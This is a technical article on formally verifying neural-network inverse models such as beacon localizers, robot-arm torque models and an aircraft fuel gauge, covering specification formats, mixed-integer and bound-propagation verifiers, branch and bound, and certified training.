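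If the network returns only torques, M is the matrix of derivatives of torque with respect to acceleration. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain that their verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds such derivatives by adding the steps of the chain rule to the network's computation and bounding the result like any other output. Bounds on derivatives can also establish monotonicity and a value for K. These bounds do not show that the inertia is correct, because doubling every mass leaves M positive definite but doubles the torques computed from it.

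### Agreement with a formula or an older controller

If h is the exact inverse of f, as the torque equation is for the one-joint arm, agreement with h is the same as a small recovery error. If h is instead wrong by up to e, a network within d of h is wrong by at most d + e.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The reference is a set of linear models, each valid in its own region, and the property is that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the local model. It is harder to prove that a network fully agrees with an older controller. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but no one has formally verified that such networks match the original policy over the full input grid.

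### Inputs that can never occur

The valid inputs of an inverse model are the outputs of the forward model, and these rarely fill a box. Suppose two beacons are 10 m apart, in the corners of one wall of a square room. A point in the room can be anywhere from 0 to 14.1 m from either beacon, but it cannot be 2 m from both, since the beacons would then be at most 4 m apart. Without noise, only about 42% of the distance pairs in the box formed by these two ranges can occur.

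The training data contain no impossible pairs, so the network may return anything for them. If an engineer uses a verifier to prove that the estimated position stays in the room over the whole box, the verifier may find a violation at an impossible pair such as (2, 2). The counterexample does violate the stated property, but it is a false alarm for the engineer.

Other inverse models have the same difficulty. If the targets for the two-link arm fill a square 4 m wide, the corners of the square lie 0.83 m beyond the arm's reach, so no network can have a round-trip error below 0.83 m there. A one-joint arm needs 14.81 N·m to accelerate upwards at 5 rad/s² from a horizontal position. If its motor supplies at most 12 N·m, a box of angles and accelerations includes motions that the arm cannot make.

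The cleanest solution is to define the domain by the causes of the readings, here the robot's position. The position ranges over the room, which is a box, and the query includes the forward model, which computes the readings from the position. Sidrane and colleagues do this, so they do not have to describe the curved set of readings. A benchmark in the 2025 competition applies the idea to images. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a given distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the original distance. The query has five inputs (the distance and four numbers that control the scene) instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate.

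If the valid set has a formula, the engineer can keep the box and weaken the condition. In the beacon example, the verifier would have to prove that for every pair (r₁, r₂) in the box,

r₁ + r₂ < 10, or |r₁ − r₂| > 10, or the estimate lies in the room.

Impossible pairs satisfy one of the first two conditions, so they no longer cause alarms. Some pairs from positions outside the room satisfy neither, but further conditions can exclude them. If each reading may be off by 0.1 m, the limits become 9.8 m for the sum and 10.2 m for the difference. Li and colleagues use the same approach for stability conditions that need to hold only in a curved region of states, because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. They warn that checking the stability condition alone over the whole box is likely to fail even when it holds in the curved region.

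### What specification formats can express

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file, which describes a violation of the property. If the verifier proves that no input satisfies this description, the property holds, and if it finds one, that input is a counterexample. The same method can show that something is possible. Fink and colleagues give the example of a cooling-tower network at CERN that should be able to command fan speeds in a certain range. The engineer asks the verifier to prove that the network never commands a speed in that range, and a counterexample shows that it can.

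Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input and one output, and has no sine or cosine. Benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the network. For the taxiing aircraft, they added connections that copy the inputs to the output so that the property could compare the two. Another benchmark in the 2025 competition uses networks that predict how power flows through an electrical grid. Its designers built the physical equations into a second part of the network, which computes how far the prediction violates them.

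Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. It allows several networks in one query, which suits inverse models well. After a line with the version number, the recovery property for one coordinate in the 10 m room could read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  P real [1,2])
  (declare-output R real [1,2]))
(declare-network g
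  (declare-input  S real [1,2])
  (declare-output Q real [1,2]))
(assert (and (>= P[0,0] 0.0) (<= P[0,0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= P[0,1] 0.0) (<= P[0,1] 10.0)))
(assert (== S[0,0] R[0,0]))
(assert (== S[0,1] R[0,1]))
(assert (or (> (- Q[0,0] P[0,0]) 1.2)
            (> (- P[0,0] Q[0,0]) 1.2)))
```

P is the true position, R is the distances the forward model computes, S is the network's input, and Q is the network's estimate. The last assertion describes an error of more than 1.2 m. To allow for bounded noise, the engineer replaces each equality with two inequalities. To measure round-trip error, the engineer feeds the output of g into f instead.

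*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition. A query can declare two networks "equal-to" each other, meaning the same file with different inputs, as a proof of monotonicity requires. It can also declare them "isomorphic-to" each other, meaning the same structure with different weights, as in a comparison before and after retraining. In both cases the verifier can reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

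The format's arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, so the forward model's square roots and sines must be in an ONNX file, as f is above. The format has no derivatives yet, although Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add them. It also does not describe behaviour over time. The type "real" in the example allows the verifier to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, even though the deployed network rounds its numbers.

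A given verifier may also not support every valid query. Tools that follow the new standard report which features they support, and the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects this information so that an engineer can search for a verifier that accepts features such as polynomial arithmetic. For tools that accept only one network, *CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* describes software that automatically merges several networks and parts of the property into a single ONNX file.

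## Prove an error bound for the network and the forward model together

A verifier could bound the true cause and the network's estimate separately and then compare the two ranges. This gives poor bounds, because the two quantities rise and fall together. Let the forward model be y = x² for x between 1 and 2, so that y runs from 1 to 4 and the exact inverse is √y. The network has a single ReLU:

N(y) = 1 + 0.4(y − 1) − 0.1143·ReLU(y − 2.25).

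Its graph consists of two straight segments that meet √y at y = 1, 2.25 and 4 and lie slightly below it between those points. The recovery error x − N(x²) has a maximum of 0.025 at x = 1.25.

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the error never exceeds 0.05. Both x and N(x²) range from 1 to 2, so a verifier that knows only these ranges can conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 1. Cutting the interval into cells tightens this bound slowly. On a cell of width w, the upper bound is w plus the true error at the cell's left end, so near x = 1.25 the cells can be no wider than 0.025, which means 40 equal cells for the whole interval. Six variables with 40 cells per axis would need 40⁶ cells, or about four billion. An early method by Zakrzewski for fuel gauges also relied on a grid, and Sidrane and colleagues reject it because the computation it needs grows exponentially with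 the number of variables.

A verifier can preserve the connection between x and N(x²) in two main ways. It can pass the network and the forward model to an optimization solver as one problem, or carry linear bounds through both.

### Mixed-integer programming

Sidrane and colleagues write the forward model and the network as constraints of a single mixed-integer linear program, then maximize the error. The maximum is a proven error bound.

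Take a ReLU t = ReLU(z) whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its encoding uses a binary variable b, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

t ≥ 0

t ≥ z

t ≤ u·b

t ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

When b = 1, the last constraint becomes t ≤ z, so t must equal z. When b = 0, the third becomes t ≤ 0, so t must be zero. The encoding is therefore exact. A ReLU whose input never changes sign needs no binary variable, because it is linear over its whole input range.

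The limits l and u greatly affect the solver's speed. A solver begins by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which relaxes the problem into an ordinary linear program. In the example, z = y − 2.25 runs from −1.25 to 1.75. At z = 0 the correct output is 0, but the relaxed program allows anything up to 0.73. With limits of −100 and 100, the encoding would still be correct, but the relaxed program would allow outputs up to 50, and the solver would have far more incorrect outputs to rule out. Sidrane and colleagues therefore first compute limits for each ReLU by minimizing and maximizing its input in the relaxed program.

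The curve y = x² cannot enter a linear program exactly, so a band of straight lines takes its place. A curve that bends upwards lies above its tangents and below its chords. With one break at x = 1.5, the band is

y ≥ 2.5x − 1.5625 and y ≥ 3.5x − 3.0625 (the tangents at 1.25 and 1.75),

y ≤ 2.5x − 1.5 if x ≤ 1.5, and y ≤ 3.5x − 3 if x ≥ 1.5 (the chords).

Both tangents hold for every x, but each chord holds only on its own half, so the program needs a binary variable only to choose between the chords. More segments make the band narrower. Sidrane and colleagues show a band for x² between 1 and 15 that has five segments below and four above and stays within 2% of the function's range.

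Under these constraints, the largest value of x − N(y) is 0.025 and the smallest is 0. The band contains pairs (x, y) that the forward model cannot produce, but they do not loosen the bound here. The engineer can bound the absolute error by running the solver twice, as here, once for the maximum and once for the minimum, or by adding a binary variable for the sign.

If the solver finishes, it returns the largest error the constraints allow and a point where that error occurs. If the engineer stops it early, its current upper bound is still valid, though looser. The drawback is the number of binary variables, which grows with every undecided ReLU and every choice of segment. Sidrane and colleagues say that their method cannot handle networks with a million or more parameters. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add in *Closing the Loop* that the network's activation functions must have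 an exact mixed-integer encoding, which rules out smooth ones.

Physics adds its own cost. A product of two variables can be rewritten with squares,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

and each square then gets a band like the one above. The new variables and segments add up quickly when products contain other products. Sidrane and colleagues found multiplication costly to enclose and expected their method to slow down if the forward model had more layers of it.

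### Linear bound propagation

The verifier α,β-CROWN treats the network, the forward model and the error as one sequence of elementary steps. For each nonlinear step, it finds one linear function below the step's output and another above it. It combines these into a linear bound on the error in terms of the original inputs. Most of the relaxations in the table come from the tutorial by Li and colleagues. Each holds for inputs between their limits l and u.

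| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Exact | Exact |
| ReLU(z), l < 0 < u | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |
| x² | A tangent | The chord |
| sin x, x from 0° to 180° | The chord | A tangent |
| sin x, x from −180° to 0° | A tangent | The chord |
| xy | l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y, or u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y | l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y, or u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y |

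If the input range of a sine includes both positive and negative angles, suitable tangents can bound the sine from above and below. The bounds for a product are called McCormick envelopes.

For the example, write t for ReLU(y − 2.25). The error is

E = x − 1 − 0.4(y − 1) + 0.1143t.

To find an upper bound, the verifier works backwards from E to x. The coefficient of t is positive, so it replaces t with its upper bound, which is 1.75(y − 1)/3. This gives

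E ≤ x − 1 − 0.333(y − 1).

The coefficient of y is negative, so the verifier now needs a lower bound on y = x². The tangent at x = 1.5 gives y ≥ 3x − 2.25. Substituting this bound cancels x and leaves E ≤ 0.083.

For the lower bound, the signs are reversed, so the verifier uses t ≥ α(y − 2.25) and the chord y ≤ 3x − 2. It proves E ≥ −0.2 with α = 0, E ≥ −0.143 with α = 1, and E ≥ −0.083 with α = 0.583. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the best α by gradient methods. The α in the verifier's name refers to this parameter.

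One pass therefore gives a proven bound of 0.083 on the absolute error, compared with 1 from the separate ranges. The bound is tighter because x stays a variable until the end, so the x in the error and the x inside N(x²) can cancel.

Relaxing a ReLU requires bounds on its input. The verifier can get these by running the same procedure on the calculation that produces that input. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a GPU can run many passes in parallel.

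### Branch and bound

The bound of 0.083 isn't enough to prove 0.05, so the verifier splits the interval at x = 1.5 and bounds each half separately.

For x between 1 and 1.5, y lies between 1 and 2.25. The ReLU is off throughout and the error is x − 0.6 − 0.4x². The tangent at 1.25 gives x² ≥ 2.5x − 1.5625, and therefore

x − N(x²) ≤ x − 0.6 − (x − 0.625) = 0.025.

The chord gives x² ≤ 2.5x − 1.5, and therefore

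x − N(x²) ≥ x − 0.6 − (x − 0.6) = 0.

For x between 1.5 and 2, y lies between 2.25 and 4 and the ReLU is always on. The same steps, with the tangent at 1.75 and the chord of that half, show that the error is between 0 and 0.018.

So 0 ≤ x − N(x²) ≤ 0.025 for every x from 1 to 2. Both bounds are exact, since the error is 0 at x = 1 and 0.025 at x = 1.25. The proof used two cells instead of 40.

Part of the gain is general, because the chord and the midpoint tangent differ from x² by at most w²/4 on a cell of width w. Halving the cell therefore divides this gap by four, while the looseness from separate ranges only halves. The rest of the gain was luck, because the midpoint of the interval is also where the ReLU switches on. When the two don't coincide, the verifier can split on the ReLU and treat y ≤ 2.25 and y ≥ 2.25 as separate cases. To benefit from that split, it has to include the new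 condition in the linear bounds, which it does with an extra multiplier, the β in its name, optimized together with α.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose which input to split. The simpler way is to choose the input with the widest side of the box. The other, which usually works better, is to multiply each side's width by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and choose the input with the largest product.

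Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, splitting on the binary variables and solving a linear program for each case. This gives tighter bounds than a propagation pass but takes much longer. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines the two methods for smaller networks by using bound propagation to compute the limits for each ReLU in a mixed-integer program (Kaulen and colleagues).

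### Sines and products in the physics

The gravity torque of the one-joint arm is 9.81·sin(angle) N·m. For angles from 0° to 90°, the chord between the curve's endpoints lies as much as 2.07 N·m below the curve, which is too loose to prove an error bound of 0.5 N·m. Splitting the range into three 30° pieces, each with its own chord, reduces the largest gap to 0.32 N·m.

Products are harder because they curve in two variables at once. The torque of the two-link arm contains the product of cos b, where b is the elbow angle, and a joint acceleration. If cos b lies between 0 and 1 and the acceleration between −5 and 5 rad/s², either of the lower bounds in the table can be too low by up to 10 N·m. Their average is too low by at most 5 N·m. A linear or mixed-integer program can impose both bounds, which reduces the largest error to 2.5 N·m. Halving both ranges divides all of these errors by four.

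For a long time verifiers split only inputs and ReLUs. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended splitting to the range of any nonlinear step, including sines and products. Zero is the obvious place to split a ReLU, but a sine has no such point, and the middle of the range is often a poor choice. Their program, GenBaB, precomputes a table of split points for many possible ranges, choosing the points that leave the smallest area between the lower and upper bounding lines. To choose which step to split, it uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would help.

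They tested GenBaB on image classifiers with sine activations, using 100 properties that a basic propagation pass could not prove. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of them. Splitting in the middle of the range, with an older rule for choosing which step to split, raised this to 9. The new rule raised it to 56, and adding the stored split points raised it to 60. Choosing which step to split therefore mattered much more than choosing where to split it.

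GenBaB was also tested on the power-grid benchmark. This benchmark is closer to an inverse model because the verifier checks the network together with physical equations, which here contain sines, products and squares. Of 23 properties, one was false and GenBaB proved the other 22. It proved only 16 without splitting, and 21 when it could split only ReLUs.

Some forward models don't break down neatly into elementary steps. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plant's equations on each small region with a first-order Taylor expansion and proven bounds on the remainder. For x² around 1.25, on the interval from 1 to 1.5, the expansion is 2.5x − 1.5625 and the remainder lies between 0 and 0.0625. The resulting lower and upper bounds are the same tangent and chord as before. When the plant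 has no formula, the method can derive linear bounds from a Lipschitz constant instead.

They verified networks that mark out a safe set of states for a controlled system. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that reasons about nonlinear formulas directly, on networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. On two of the systems, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took about 11 and 30 minutes. On a third, it took 25 seconds and dReal timed out. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds and about 9,000 regions. The slowest case had only two layers of 64 but took 36 minutes and three million regions. Network size therefore does not reliably predict how much computation a proof needs, which also depends on the number of state variables, the equations and how close the property comes to failing.

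Akinwande and colleagues combine the bands used in mixed-integer programming with linear bound propagation. They store a lower and an upper value of the physical function at each point of a grid, chosen so that interpolation between the points encloses the function. To get a linear lower bound over a whole box, they choose a slope and lower the line until it lies on or below every stored lower value. For x² with grid points at 1, 1.5 and 2, the two tangents used earlier give stored lower values of 0.9375, 2.1875 and 3.9375. A slope of 3 gives the line 3x − 2.3125, which is slightly looser than the true tangent, 3x − 2.25, but is calculated from the stored values alone.

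The same construction works for functions of several variables, which a verifier would otherwise have to relax one elementary step at a time. The accompanying algorithm, CLIPPER, can split either a ReLU or one of these bands. CLIPPER was built for networks in a feedback loop, but the construction also applies to a forward model because it only requires a physical function over a box.

### When the answer is "unknown"

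α,β-CROWN usually starts with a gradient search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a single propagation pass and then branch and bound, with further searches inside the smaller regions. If time runs out first, the engineer has to find out whether the network is bad or the bounds are loose.

It is most useful to compare the proven upper bound with the largest error that any search has found. Before the split in the x² example, the proven bound was 0.083 and a search would have found an error of 0.025. A requirement of 0.05 lies between them, so it may well hold and is worth more computation. A requirement of 0.02 is false because the error at x = 1.25 exceeds it. More splitting cannot help, so either the network or the requirement has to change. If the largest error found is only just below the requirement, the property may be true but take a lot of computation to prove, since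 the bounds must then be almost exact.

When Sidrane and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, they take the point where the solver found the largest error and run it through the original forward model and the network. In the room with two beacons, the resulting errors were close to the proven bound, so the straight-line bands had loosened it only slightly. A close match shows that the bound is nearly tight, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is loose. In the program for the x² example, every x from about 1.03 to 1.5 reaches the maximum of 0.025. If the solver returns x = 1.5, the true error there is zero, even though the bound is exact. After a mismatch, an engineer should start a local search from the returned point before concluding that the relaxation is loose.

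The location of the undecided regions can also help explain why they remain undecided. Vertovec and colleagues found that their method had to use its smallest regions where the safety condition was close to failing. If the undecided regions shrink towards one spot and their bounds level off above the limit, the true error there probably exceeds the limit. If the bounds keep falling with each split, more time may be enough. For an inverse model, the engineer should also check whether the undecided regions are near singular positions of the forward model, where the difficulty may come from the task itself.

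In that case, the remedy is to prove the bound over a smaller domain. Something else, such as a limit in the trajectory planner, must then keep the system inside that domain. A smaller domain also helps when the proof fails because the relaxation is too loose, since every linear bound gets tighter as its range narrows.

More splits are the easiest remedy to try, since they need only time. The drawback, described in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), is that the tree of subproblems grows exponentially. Splitting each of six inputs into two pieces gives 64 boxes, and splitting each into ten gives a million. Verifiers therefore tighten the bounds after each split to close more branches early.

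Tighter relaxations reduce the number of splits. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gets them from linear bounds that the verifier has already computed and would normally discard. In the x² example, the lower bound with α = 0 was 0.2 − 0.2x. Its minimum of −0.2 does not prove that the error stays above −0.05. For every x below 1.25, however, the line is above −0.05, so that quarter of the interval needs no more work on the lower side. The line for α = 1 proves the same for every x above 1.65. A verifier that checks only the minimum splits the whole interval, while Clip-and-Verify first cuts the proven part off the box. It can also use the same linear constraints to tighten the limits on individual neurons, which is called complete clipping.

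The number of subproblems is a poor measure of how much time clipping saves. On a benchmark of neural controllers with stability conditions, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the running time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took longer. On another benchmark, which tests networks used in computer systems such as databases, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but raised the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Cutting only the box was faster, at 1,194 seconds.

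The gains were larger on hard control problems. For a drone model that moves in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. With complete clipping, it finished in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems. On a version with a larger region of states, complete clipping took 29 hours, while cutting only the box did not finish within three days.

### Training for verifiability

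Two networks can give identical outputs and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. If we add two more ReLUs to the network in the x² example, both computing ReLU(y − 2), with output weights of 5 and −5, they cancel exactly and the network's outputs do not change. A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot account for the cancellation, so the error bound from a single pass rises from 0.083 to about 3.4. Ordinary training does not discourage similar near-cancellations, because they do not affect the loss.

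Training on counterexamples doesn't solve this. The engineer searches for inputs that violate the property, adds them to the training data and repeats until the search finds none. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, point out that this corrects the network's values at individual points but doesn't tighten the bounds a verifier later computes. Even if the property then holds, proving it may still take hours.

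Their method, CT-BaB, includes the proven bounds in the training loss. Each step of linear bound propagation is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the weights would move the proven bound. The training data are boxes that together cover the whole domain, and the loss penalizes each box on which the proven bound still violates the property. After each pass through the data, the program splits every unproven box in two along the input whose split reduces the loss most, so it uses small boxes only where the property is hard to prove. A second loss term penalizes violations found by gradient search, which quickly removes most real counterexamples.

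The experiments tested controllers guaranteed to return the system to rest from every state in some region. When the controller knew the planar drone's full state, the final verification took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, and the guaranteed region was 16 times larger than with the best earlier method, which trained on counterexamples. When the controller had to estimate the state from measurements, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times larger. Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup for a planar drone, with a network that is five times faster to verify.

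The method also applies to properties other than stability. For an inverse model, the engineer would cover the set of causes with boxes, propagate bounds through the forward model and the network, and penalize every box on which the bound on ‖g(f(x)) − x‖ exceeds the limit. A final proof is still needed after training, since some boxes may remain unproven. The verifier can start from the boxes from training, so it has much less splitting to do.

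## Worked case: an aircraft fuel gauge

Aircraft often carry fuel in their wings, where no instrument can weigh it directly. A gauge has to infer the mass from pressure sensors in the tank, but the pressures also change when the aircraft rolls, pitches or changes altitude. Combining readings over time could carry an old error into later estimates, so Sidrane and colleagues use a network that estimates the mass from a single set of readings. The aerospace company Goodrich produced the first proofs for networks of this kind two decades earlier.

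### Proofs on a grid

*Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) gave a method for verifying networks that replace large lookup tables. *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended it to networks that estimate a quantity from sensor readings. Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, sets out the details.

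The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, though Zakrzewski notes that the method extends easily to more layers. The program calculates the network's error at every point of a uniform grid, then uses Lipschitz constants to bound how much the error can grow between points. The network's own constant comes from its weights. For the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope never exceeds 1, it is the sum, over all hidden neurons, of the size of the neuron's output weight times the length of its vector of input weights.

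Suppose that two neighbouring grid points are 0.1 apart, the error is 0.02 at both, and neither the network nor the table has a slope above 1. The error is the difference between the two functions, so it can change at a rate of up to 2. Halfway between the points it is therefore at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12. This is pessimistic because it allows the network to rise while the table falls. A tighter version of the method also uses the gradients at the grid points. If the two slopes differ by at most 0.05 there, and this difference changes at a rate of at most 1, the error halfway is at most

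0.02 + 0.05 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.05² = 0.024.

For a fuel gauge, the grid covers states of the tank rather than sensor readings. A state might consist of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. A simulation converts each state into sensor readings and a true fuel mass, and the program compares the network's estimate with that mass. Sensor noise can increase the error by at most the maximum noise size times the network's Lipschitz constant. Zakrzewski points out that the bounds hold only relative to the simulation, and suggests widening the noise limits to cover any difference between simulated and real readings.

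The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculates that 20 intervals per axis give 4.08 million points for five variables, which is manageable. Ten variables give 1.67 × 10¹³ points, which would take nearly ten days to compute at 20 million points per second. At that rate, twenty variables would take more than 400 billion years.

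### Sampling instead of a grid

Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, proposed random sampling because the number of samples does not depend on the number of variables. If the error exceeds its limit with probability p, the chance of seeing no violation in M independent samples is (1 − p)^M. To show that p is below ε, the tester chooses M large enough that a network with p = ε would pass with a probability of at most δ:

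(1 − ε)^M ≤ δ, or approximately M ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 1.38 × 10¹⁰ samples. Reducing δ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the number only to 2.3 × 10¹⁰. The formula applies only if no sample violates the limit. The more general Chernoff bound, which allows for violations, requires about 10¹⁹ samples. At a millionth of a second per sample on one processor, 1.38 × 10¹⁰ samples take less than six hours and 10¹⁹ take about 317,000 years.

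However, ε is the failure probability of a single estimate, whereas aviation requirements usually limit failures per flight hour. A gauge that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 estimates an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per estimate. (The patent application gives 2.78 × 10⁻¹³, which is ten times too high.) With δ = 10⁻⁶, the tester would need about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples, which would take about 16 years at one microsecond per sample.

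The requirement is less strict if a single bad estimate does no harm. If the rest of the system reacts only to three bad estimates in a row, a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per estimate is low enough, provided the failures are independent. Zakrzewski notes that this is unlikely. A tenth of a second later, the tank is in nearly the same state, so a network that has just failed will probably fail again.

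Zakrzewski also argues that certification authorities could accept a small statistical uncertainty from sampling, because even a deterministic proof relies on a model, and engineers usually know the model's error only statistically. This argument is reasonable, but the model's error remains with either method.

### From four unknowns to twelve readings

Sidrane and colleagues returned to the problem in 2022 with a fuel model adapted from Zakrzewski's. The state has four variables: fuel mass, roll, pitch and ambient air pressure. The forward model converts them into readings from nine pressure sensors and a three-axis accelerometer, each with its own Gaussian noise. The network has to recover only the fuel mass.

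Each pressure reading follows

pressure = max(fuel height − sensor height, 0) · ρa/c + air pressure + noise,

where ρ is the fuel density, a is the size of the acceleration and c is a scaling factor. The maximum is there because a sensor above the fuel measures only the air. If all nine sensors were above the fuel, the readings would not depend on its mass at all, and no inverse would exist. The sensor heights depend on the sines and cosines of roll and pitch, and on how far the wings bend under their load.

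The network has twelve inputs, hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 ReLUs, and one output, for a total of 108 ReLUs and 3,321 learned parameters. The proof uses the straight-line bands and mixed-integer encoding described earlier.

The forward model has no formula for the height of the fuel above a given point, which depends on the fuel's volume, the roll and pitch, and the shape of the tank. Sidrane and colleagues took these heights from lookup tables calculated from a computer-aided design (CAD) model of the tank. The tables divide the domain into 7,488 cells. Without the tables, the whole problem would have fitted into one mixed-integer program.

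### Solving 7,488 programs

The cells are independent, so a cluster can solve them in parallel. But preparing the program for one cell takes several minutes, because the software has to enclose every nonlinear function and calculate limits for every ReLU. Doing this separately for each cell would have taken days. Sidrane and colleagues instead prepared one program for the whole domain, copied it for each cell, and added constraints to restrict each copy to its cell. The ReLU limits in each copy are valid for the whole domain and therefore wider than necessary for the cell, which leaves more work for the solver.

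Sampling reduced the running time by up to 16%. Before solving a cell, the program evaluates the true forward model and the network at random points in the cell and records the largest error. It then adds a constraint that the maximum error must exceed this value, so the solver can discard any branch whose upper bound is lower. This does not weaken the proof, because the sampled error occurs at a point in the cell.

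The whole computation took 1.52 hours on five servers with 148 processor cores in total. That averages 0.73 seconds per cell, though each cell took longer than that because the servers worked on several at once.

### What the noise cut-off leaves out

As in the beacon room, the proof cuts each noise off at three standard deviations. For two beacons, that range held 99.46% of the probability. For the fuel gauge's twelve independent noises, it holds only 0.9973¹² = 96.8%. Sidrane and colleagues ran the proof at four noise levels:

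| Cut-off, in standard deviations | Probability covered | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0.72 hours |
| 1 | 1.02% | 1.17 hours |
| 2 | 57.12% | 1.34 hours |
| 3 | 96.81% | 1.52 hours |

A single noise term stays within one standard deviation 68% of the time, but all twelve do so together only about 1% of the time. Even at three standard deviations, 3.2% of readings fall outside the range the proof covers. For a gauge that runs ten times a second, that is about 19 estimates a minute whose errors the proof does not limit, though those errors may still be small.

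Widening the cut-off to four standard deviations would leave out only 0.08% of readings, and widening it to 6.5 would leave out about one in a billion. But the error bound would grow, and the result would depend on the noise being Gaussian far out in its tails, where engineers have few measurements to check that assumption.

The cut-off also makes the bound pessimistic in another way, because it allows all twelve noises to reach their limits together, in whatever combination makes the estimate least accurate. That combination is a corner of a twelve-dimensional box and lies 3√12 = 10.4 standard deviations from the centre. A ball that contains the same 96.8% of the probability has a radius of only 4.7 standard deviations. A proof over the ball might therefore give a smaller error bound, but a linear program can only approximate the ball's curved boundary.

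### Where errors come from in the beacon room

The two-beacon problem shows how much of an error bound can come from the sensors alone. Its proven limits of 3.95 and 3.96 feet do not measure how much of the error comes from the network.

In the earlier example of a 10 m room with beacons at both ends of one wall, assume each distance reading can be wrong by 0.1 m. If the robot is equally far from both beacons, and one reading is 0.1 m too long and the other 0.1 m too short, an exact inverse misjudges the robot's position along the wall by 0.10 m when it is at the wall and by 0.22 m when it is 10 m away.

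The distance from the wall behaves differently. If both readings are 0.1 m too long, the exact inverse overestimates this distance by 0.11 m when the robot is 10 m away, but by 1.0 m when it is at the wall. Close to the wall, moving slightly farther away hardly changes either reading, so a small error in the readings produces a large error in the estimated distance.

No estimator can avoid this error, because a robot at the wall and one 1.43 m away can both produce two readings of 5.1 m. Both robots then get the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least 0.71 m for at least one of them.

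If the beacons are on the wall where y is large, this geometry would explain why Sidrane and colleagues found larger errors in x at small y and in y at large y. An engineer can calculate the unavoidable error at each position and compare it with the proven bound. Retraining the network may be enough if the bound is much larger than the unavoidable error, but if the two are close, only better sensors or another beacon will help.

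### A tight bound on a weak network

The largest proven error bound for the fuel gauge was about 15%, and most cells had a bound between 5% and 10%. In ordinary tests, the same network had been more accurate than both linear regression and the Bayesian sampling method.

The proven bounds could have been this large even if the network's actual errors were small. To check, Sidrane and colleagues ran the solver's worst point from each cell through the original forward model, as they had for the beacons. The resulting errors were close to the bounds, so the network does make errors of about that size. Random sampling had missed them, even with 63,000 samples for each range of fuel mass.

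Sensor noise does not seem to be the main cause, since most cells were in the 5% to 10% range at every noise level. Sidrane and colleagues suggest retraining with more data from the corner of the roll and pitch range where the errors were largest.

They also propose that regulators look at the percentage of the domain in which the proven error stays below each level. This is more informative than a single worst case, but it counts every part of the domain equally. An aircraft spends far more time in level flight than at extreme angles, so a regulator would also need to know which cells have the large errors. The proof also limits only the absolute error, although overestimating the remaining fuel is more dangerous than underestimating it. Bounding the overestimate separately would only require changing the quantity that the solver maximizes.

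The proof assumes the CAD tables are correct, so it does not cover errors in them. It also fixes the magnitude of the acceleration at 10 m/s², although the magnitude changes in a steep turn or in turbulence. Letting such constants vary would add more of the products that slow the method down.

Moving fuel is a more basic difficulty. A patent for a different kind of gauge, *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network*, points out that one set of readings does not uniquely determine the state of the tank during sudden changes, such as a change of attitude. A network that also receives earlier readings can estimate that state more accurately, but each additional reading makes the proof harder.

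### Later proofs for other inverse networks

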